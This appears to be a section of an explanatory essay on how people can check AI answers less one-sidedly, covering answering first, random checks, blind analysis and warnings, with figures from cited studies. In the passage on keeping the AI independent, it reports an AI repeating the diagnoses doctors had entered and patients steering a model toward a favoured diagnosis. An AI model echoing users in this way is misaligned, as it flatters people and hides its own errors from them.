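People can check more answers without becoming less one-sided. Suppose the user in the example with 1,000 questions checks 30% of contradicting answers and 5% of agreeing ones, and so finds 45 of the AI's 200 errors. If a warning doubled both rates, the user would make 290 checks and find 90 errors, but would still be six times as likely to check a contradicting answer as an agreeing one. If the user spread those 290 checks evenly over all the answers, they would find only about 58 errors.

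Getting people to check more is therefore a separate aim from getting them to check more evenly, and more even checking has a drawback. Most remedies aim to increase checking. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts methods for reducing overreliance on AI into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Either kind could increase checking, but neither specifically targets answers that match people's beliefs.

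Two experiments come close to testing the second aim. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared how often radiologists wanted a second opinion when an AI agreed with them and when it disagreed. Leung and Urminsky asked people to consider the opposite search, which roughly halved the gap between the conclusions of people who had searched in opposite directions.

### Answering before the AI does

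A person who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's can tell when the two conflict, a warning they wouldn't get if they read the AI's answer without forming a view. In the example, a user who answers first will disagree with 140 of the AI's 200 errors.

The drawback is that the other 60 errors now seem to confirm the person's guess. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite experiments in which advice close to a person's own estimate raised their confidence even when it barely changed the estimate. Agreement with a mere guess is no evidence that the AI is right, so it would help to let people record "no idea" instead of forcing them to guess.

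In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's conclusions from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's conclusions and could then revise them. For each finding, the radiologists also said whether they would want a colleague's opinion.

| Share of findings on which radiologists wanted a second opinion | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
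|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported the finding, AI didn't | 11% | 6% |
| AI reported the finding, radiologist didn't | 2% | 1% |
| Both reported the finding | 1% | 3% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's conclusions from the start and reported a finding wanted a second opinion about eleven times as often when the AI disagreed as when it agreed. For those who answered before seeing the AI's conclusions, the ratio was only about two, probably because they had already decided whether they wanted a second opinion and didn't change that decision afterward. They also changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses.

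These ratios are very rough, because the groups were small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Nobody actually consulted a colleague. The gap also narrowed partly because the answer-first group wanted fewer second opinions after contradictions, which isn't obviously an improvement. Fogliato and colleagues think the other group may have taken the AI's advice more seriously.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate (90%) as those who saw the AI from the start (91%). On the findings with the clearest right answers, the answer-first group did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the answer-first group found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group.

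Committing to an answer may also make people cling to it. The radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses the AI disagreed with. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people rated their confidence in their own answers on a five-point scale. With each extra point, the odds that they would adopt the AI's conflicting answer fell by 42%, after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right.

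**Keeping the AI independent too.** Answering first loses much of its value if the person then shows the answer to the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors did this, and the AI often repeated the diagnoses they had entered. Doctors who answered first scored 82% overall, not significantly different from the 85% scored by those who started with the AI. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, those who started with the AI scored about nine points higher. The AI's copying may be one reason. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, warn that patients can steer an AI in the same way by telling it which diagnosis they favour.

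A person's own answers can also stop being independent over time. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 people predicted how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release. People without advice put the risk at zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and these were more accurate than their predictions on average. The algorithm never predicted zero. People who made their own predictions first but always saw the algorithm's afterwards learned to imitate it and almost stopped predicting zero.

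Noti and Chen reduced this problem in another group by using a program that showed the algorithm's prediction only when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's first prediction. These people kept predicting zero about as often as people without advice. They also scored higher than those who always saw the algorithm's prediction (0.781 against 0.770, on a scale where 1 is perfect).

This design could prevent some false confirmation because the AI doesn't announce when it agrees. But users who learned how it worked could take silence as agreement. The program also needs a record of past predictions and outcomes to learn from, which few chatbot users could supply.

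People can also answer the question themselves first, then ask the AI for missing considerations instead of a verdict. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who had enough time and got access to an AI late in the task were less biased towards their own side than people with no AI. Of the 48 people in the late-access group, 15 became less one-sided while using the AI. Some had asked it for pros and cons.

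### Checking some agreements at random

A user can also reserve some checks for answers that agree with their beliefs and let a die or a program choose which of those answers to check, so that their beliefs can't influence the choice. Ideally, the program should choose before the user reads the answer, so that the user isn't tempted to skip an awkward one.

Suppose the user has time to check the AI's answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions, picks them at random within each group, always finds the truth, and weights the results to allow for the different checking rates. The last column shows the standard error, a measure of how far the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy would typically be from the real 80%.

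| Contradictions checked | Agreements checked | AI errors found, on average | Standard error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 36.8 | No estimate possible |
| 80 | 20 | 31.4 | 4.4 points |
| 50 | 50 | 23.3 | 3.5 points |
| 38 | 62 | 20.0 | 3.6 points |
| 0 | 100 | 9.7 | No estimate possible |

Moving the first 20 checks to agreements finds about five fewer errors but gives the user a usable estimate of the AI's accuracy. Moving another 30 misses eight more errors and improves the estimate by less than a point, so roughly the 80–20 split is sensible for most people.

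Under the 80–20 split, the user still checks 21% of contradictions but only 3% of agreements. Because the user knows both rates and can correct for them, random checks can give an unbiased estimate even though the checking is uneven. However, 20 checks will find only about two of the 60 shared errors on average.

There is also a 13% chance that they turn up none. A user can't conclude much from one round, but five similar rounds would cut the standard error to about two points if the AI and the kinds of question stay the same.

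If the user can add 20 checks instead of taking them from contradictions, they can estimate accuracy with little net loss. In the earlier example, a check takes 1 unit of effort and catches 90% of errors, each of which would do 10 units of harm. The extra checks would take 20 units of effort and prevent about 17 units of harm, a net loss of about 3 units. Taking the checks from contradictions would lead to about 49 units of extra harm.

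A hospital or an AI developer has more reason than an individual to do this extra work, because it can use the estimate to decide how thousands of people should rely on the system.

### Choosing the checks before seeing the result

Physicists noticed decades ago that they also check results one-sidedly. According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, a physicist whose result disagrees with accepted theory looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. The bugs are real, but the physicist stops looking once the result seems right, even if the analysis is still unsound.

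The habit could make published results agree too well. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives the example of a set of measurements comparing the lifetimes of particles called B mesons. They agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. That is suspicious, though it doesn't show that any particular measurement was biased.

Blind analysis is a way to stop the result from influencing the checks. The analysts work without seeing the real answer until they have settled on their method. In one experiment that Roodman describes, a computer program showed the physicists a disguised version of their result:

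hidden value = (1 or −1) × real value + secret constant.

The program also chose the sign at random and kept it secret, so the physicists couldn't tell whether a correction had moved the real value up or down. They removed the disguise only a week before announcing the result.

The same trick would work for research that uses AI. Suppose a researcher who favours later school start times has an AI agent estimate their effect on test scores, and the real estimate is a gain of 3 points. A program flips the sign and adds 7 before showing her the result, so she sees −3 + 7 = 4. She then finds a mistake in the AI's code, and fixing it changes the displayed figure to 5. The real estimate has fallen to 2. Because she can't tell whether the real estimate supports her view, her preference for one answer can't affect when she stops checking.

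Blinding works only if the analysts accept the result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that they must agree beforehand to keep it without changing any step of the analysis. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) makes an exception for problems it would be stupid to ignore, such as when every supposed sign of dark matter appears at midnight on the first weekend of the month.

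In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt blind analysis. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that researchers can keep analyzing the data after seeing the result, but should label that work "post-blind" so that readers trust it less.

The evidence that blinding works is mostly anecdotal. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes how the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested blinding to a group that had claimed to discover free quarks, and the group never published another result on them. MacCoun wanted researchers to test blind analysis like any other treatment, measuring its drawbacks as well as its benefits.

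Blinding takes extra time. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) also argues that it can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and prevent physicists from studying unexpected events in the hidden data. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at a small part of the data first, settling on their method, and then leaving that part out of the final result.

*Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blinding for psychology and says that blinding needs at least two parties, one to disguise the data and another to analyse them. Software could disguise the data, but an AI agent that could see the real data might reveal the answer. Publishing a plan in advance is less secure than it used to be. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can immediately run an available model, look at the result and revise the analysis.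 The solution proposed in its title is to commit to a plan for a model that isn't out yet.

*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) applies blinding to the AI instead of the researcher. It replaces the names in a dataset with codes, so that a model asked to rank the items can't use what it learned about them in training. It then compares this ranking with one made using the real names. The comparison shows how much the names mattered, but not which ranking is better. A researcher could still check more carefully whichever ranking she disliked.

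A chatbot user can't easily hide an answer from herself, but she can use part of the method. The tenant could decide to look up every rule that involves more than $100 before she asks the chatbot about any of them. She could also ask a friend to look up the repainting rule without mentioning what she or the chatbot thinks.

### Considering the opposite

A prompt to consider the opposite comes later, when the person is looking for evidence or weighing it. The prompt can be simple. The symptom checker in *Mining Evidence about Your Symptoms* (2025) asks people who report a symptom to think about when it doesn't occur. Someone who blames their headaches on coffee would have to think about the days when they drank coffee and felt fine.

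Leung and Urminsky's result is the best evidence that such a prompt can make a search less one-sided, although they told people which way to search. Another option is to give people broader search results without asking them to do anything.

An AI can also play devil's advocate. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system that does this in group decisions. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) proposes that an AI raise counterarguments before a group meets and leave the group to judge them. It warns that people may otherwise defer to the AI critic instead of thinking for themselves.

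That danger is greatest if the AI challenges people on answers where it had agreed with them. In the example, 560 of the 620 agreeing answers are right, so challenges would do more harm than good unless they were more than nine times as likely to make people abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

People don't seem to be nearly that discerning. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges gave up about 75% of their wrong answers and 51% of their right ones when a single adviser argued against them. At those rates, challenging every agreement would correct about 45 of the 60 shared errors and spoil about 284 right answers. A devil's advocate should therefore point people to outside evidence instead of trying to win the argument.

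Showing people both sides doesn't reliably help. Formal debates between AI systems have had some success, but in a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, AI-written arguments for both answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

### Slowing people down and warning them

Some interfaces use what researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which try to make people think before they accept an answer. They may, for example, show the AI's advice only on request or after a wait. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced overreliance, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

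Extra time alone may help. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people with 10. Rewards can help too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people relied less on bad advice and performed better when their incentives were changed. But people could accept fewer wrong answers without checking more evenly, just by overriding the AI more often when it contradicts them.

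Warnings about errors can increase checking. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, played recruiters and chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could find these mistakes by opening pages with more information about each applicant.

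One group read a warning that similar systems sometimes make errors and that verifying the ratings was essential. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed pages about applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8.3 in the control group. The difference was similar in the second task but not statistically significant. In that task, however, the warned group opened significantly more transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot.

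The warning didn't detectably improve people's choices. The warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the best five applicants in each task, while the control group averaged 4.10 in the first task and 4.46 in the second. The control group's high scores left little room for improvement. But the warned group rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5), so the warning may have made people more satisfied with their decisions without making them more accurate.

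Another group read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it. They checked no more than the control group. This is surprising because Kunda's review found that people reason more carefully when they know in advance that they must justify themselves. Kupfer and colleagues suggest it may matter whether people feel responsible for how they decide or only for the outcome.

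Neither message addressed one-sided checking, and the participants had no earlier opinion of the applicants for the dashboard to confirm or contradict.

A warning about a particular answer could help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One part of the trial's design was a general message about ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks. The other was a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families.

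Doctors who got both kinds of information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval: 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show how much each kind contributed, and it measured the doctors' reasoning, not how often they looked anything up.

Still, the traffic light has an advantage over a general warning because it can turn red even on an answer the doctor already agrees with. That could make checking less one-sided, but the trial's main result doesn't separate recommendations that matched doctors' first impressions from those that didn't. The light will also stay green when the three models share the doctor's mistake.
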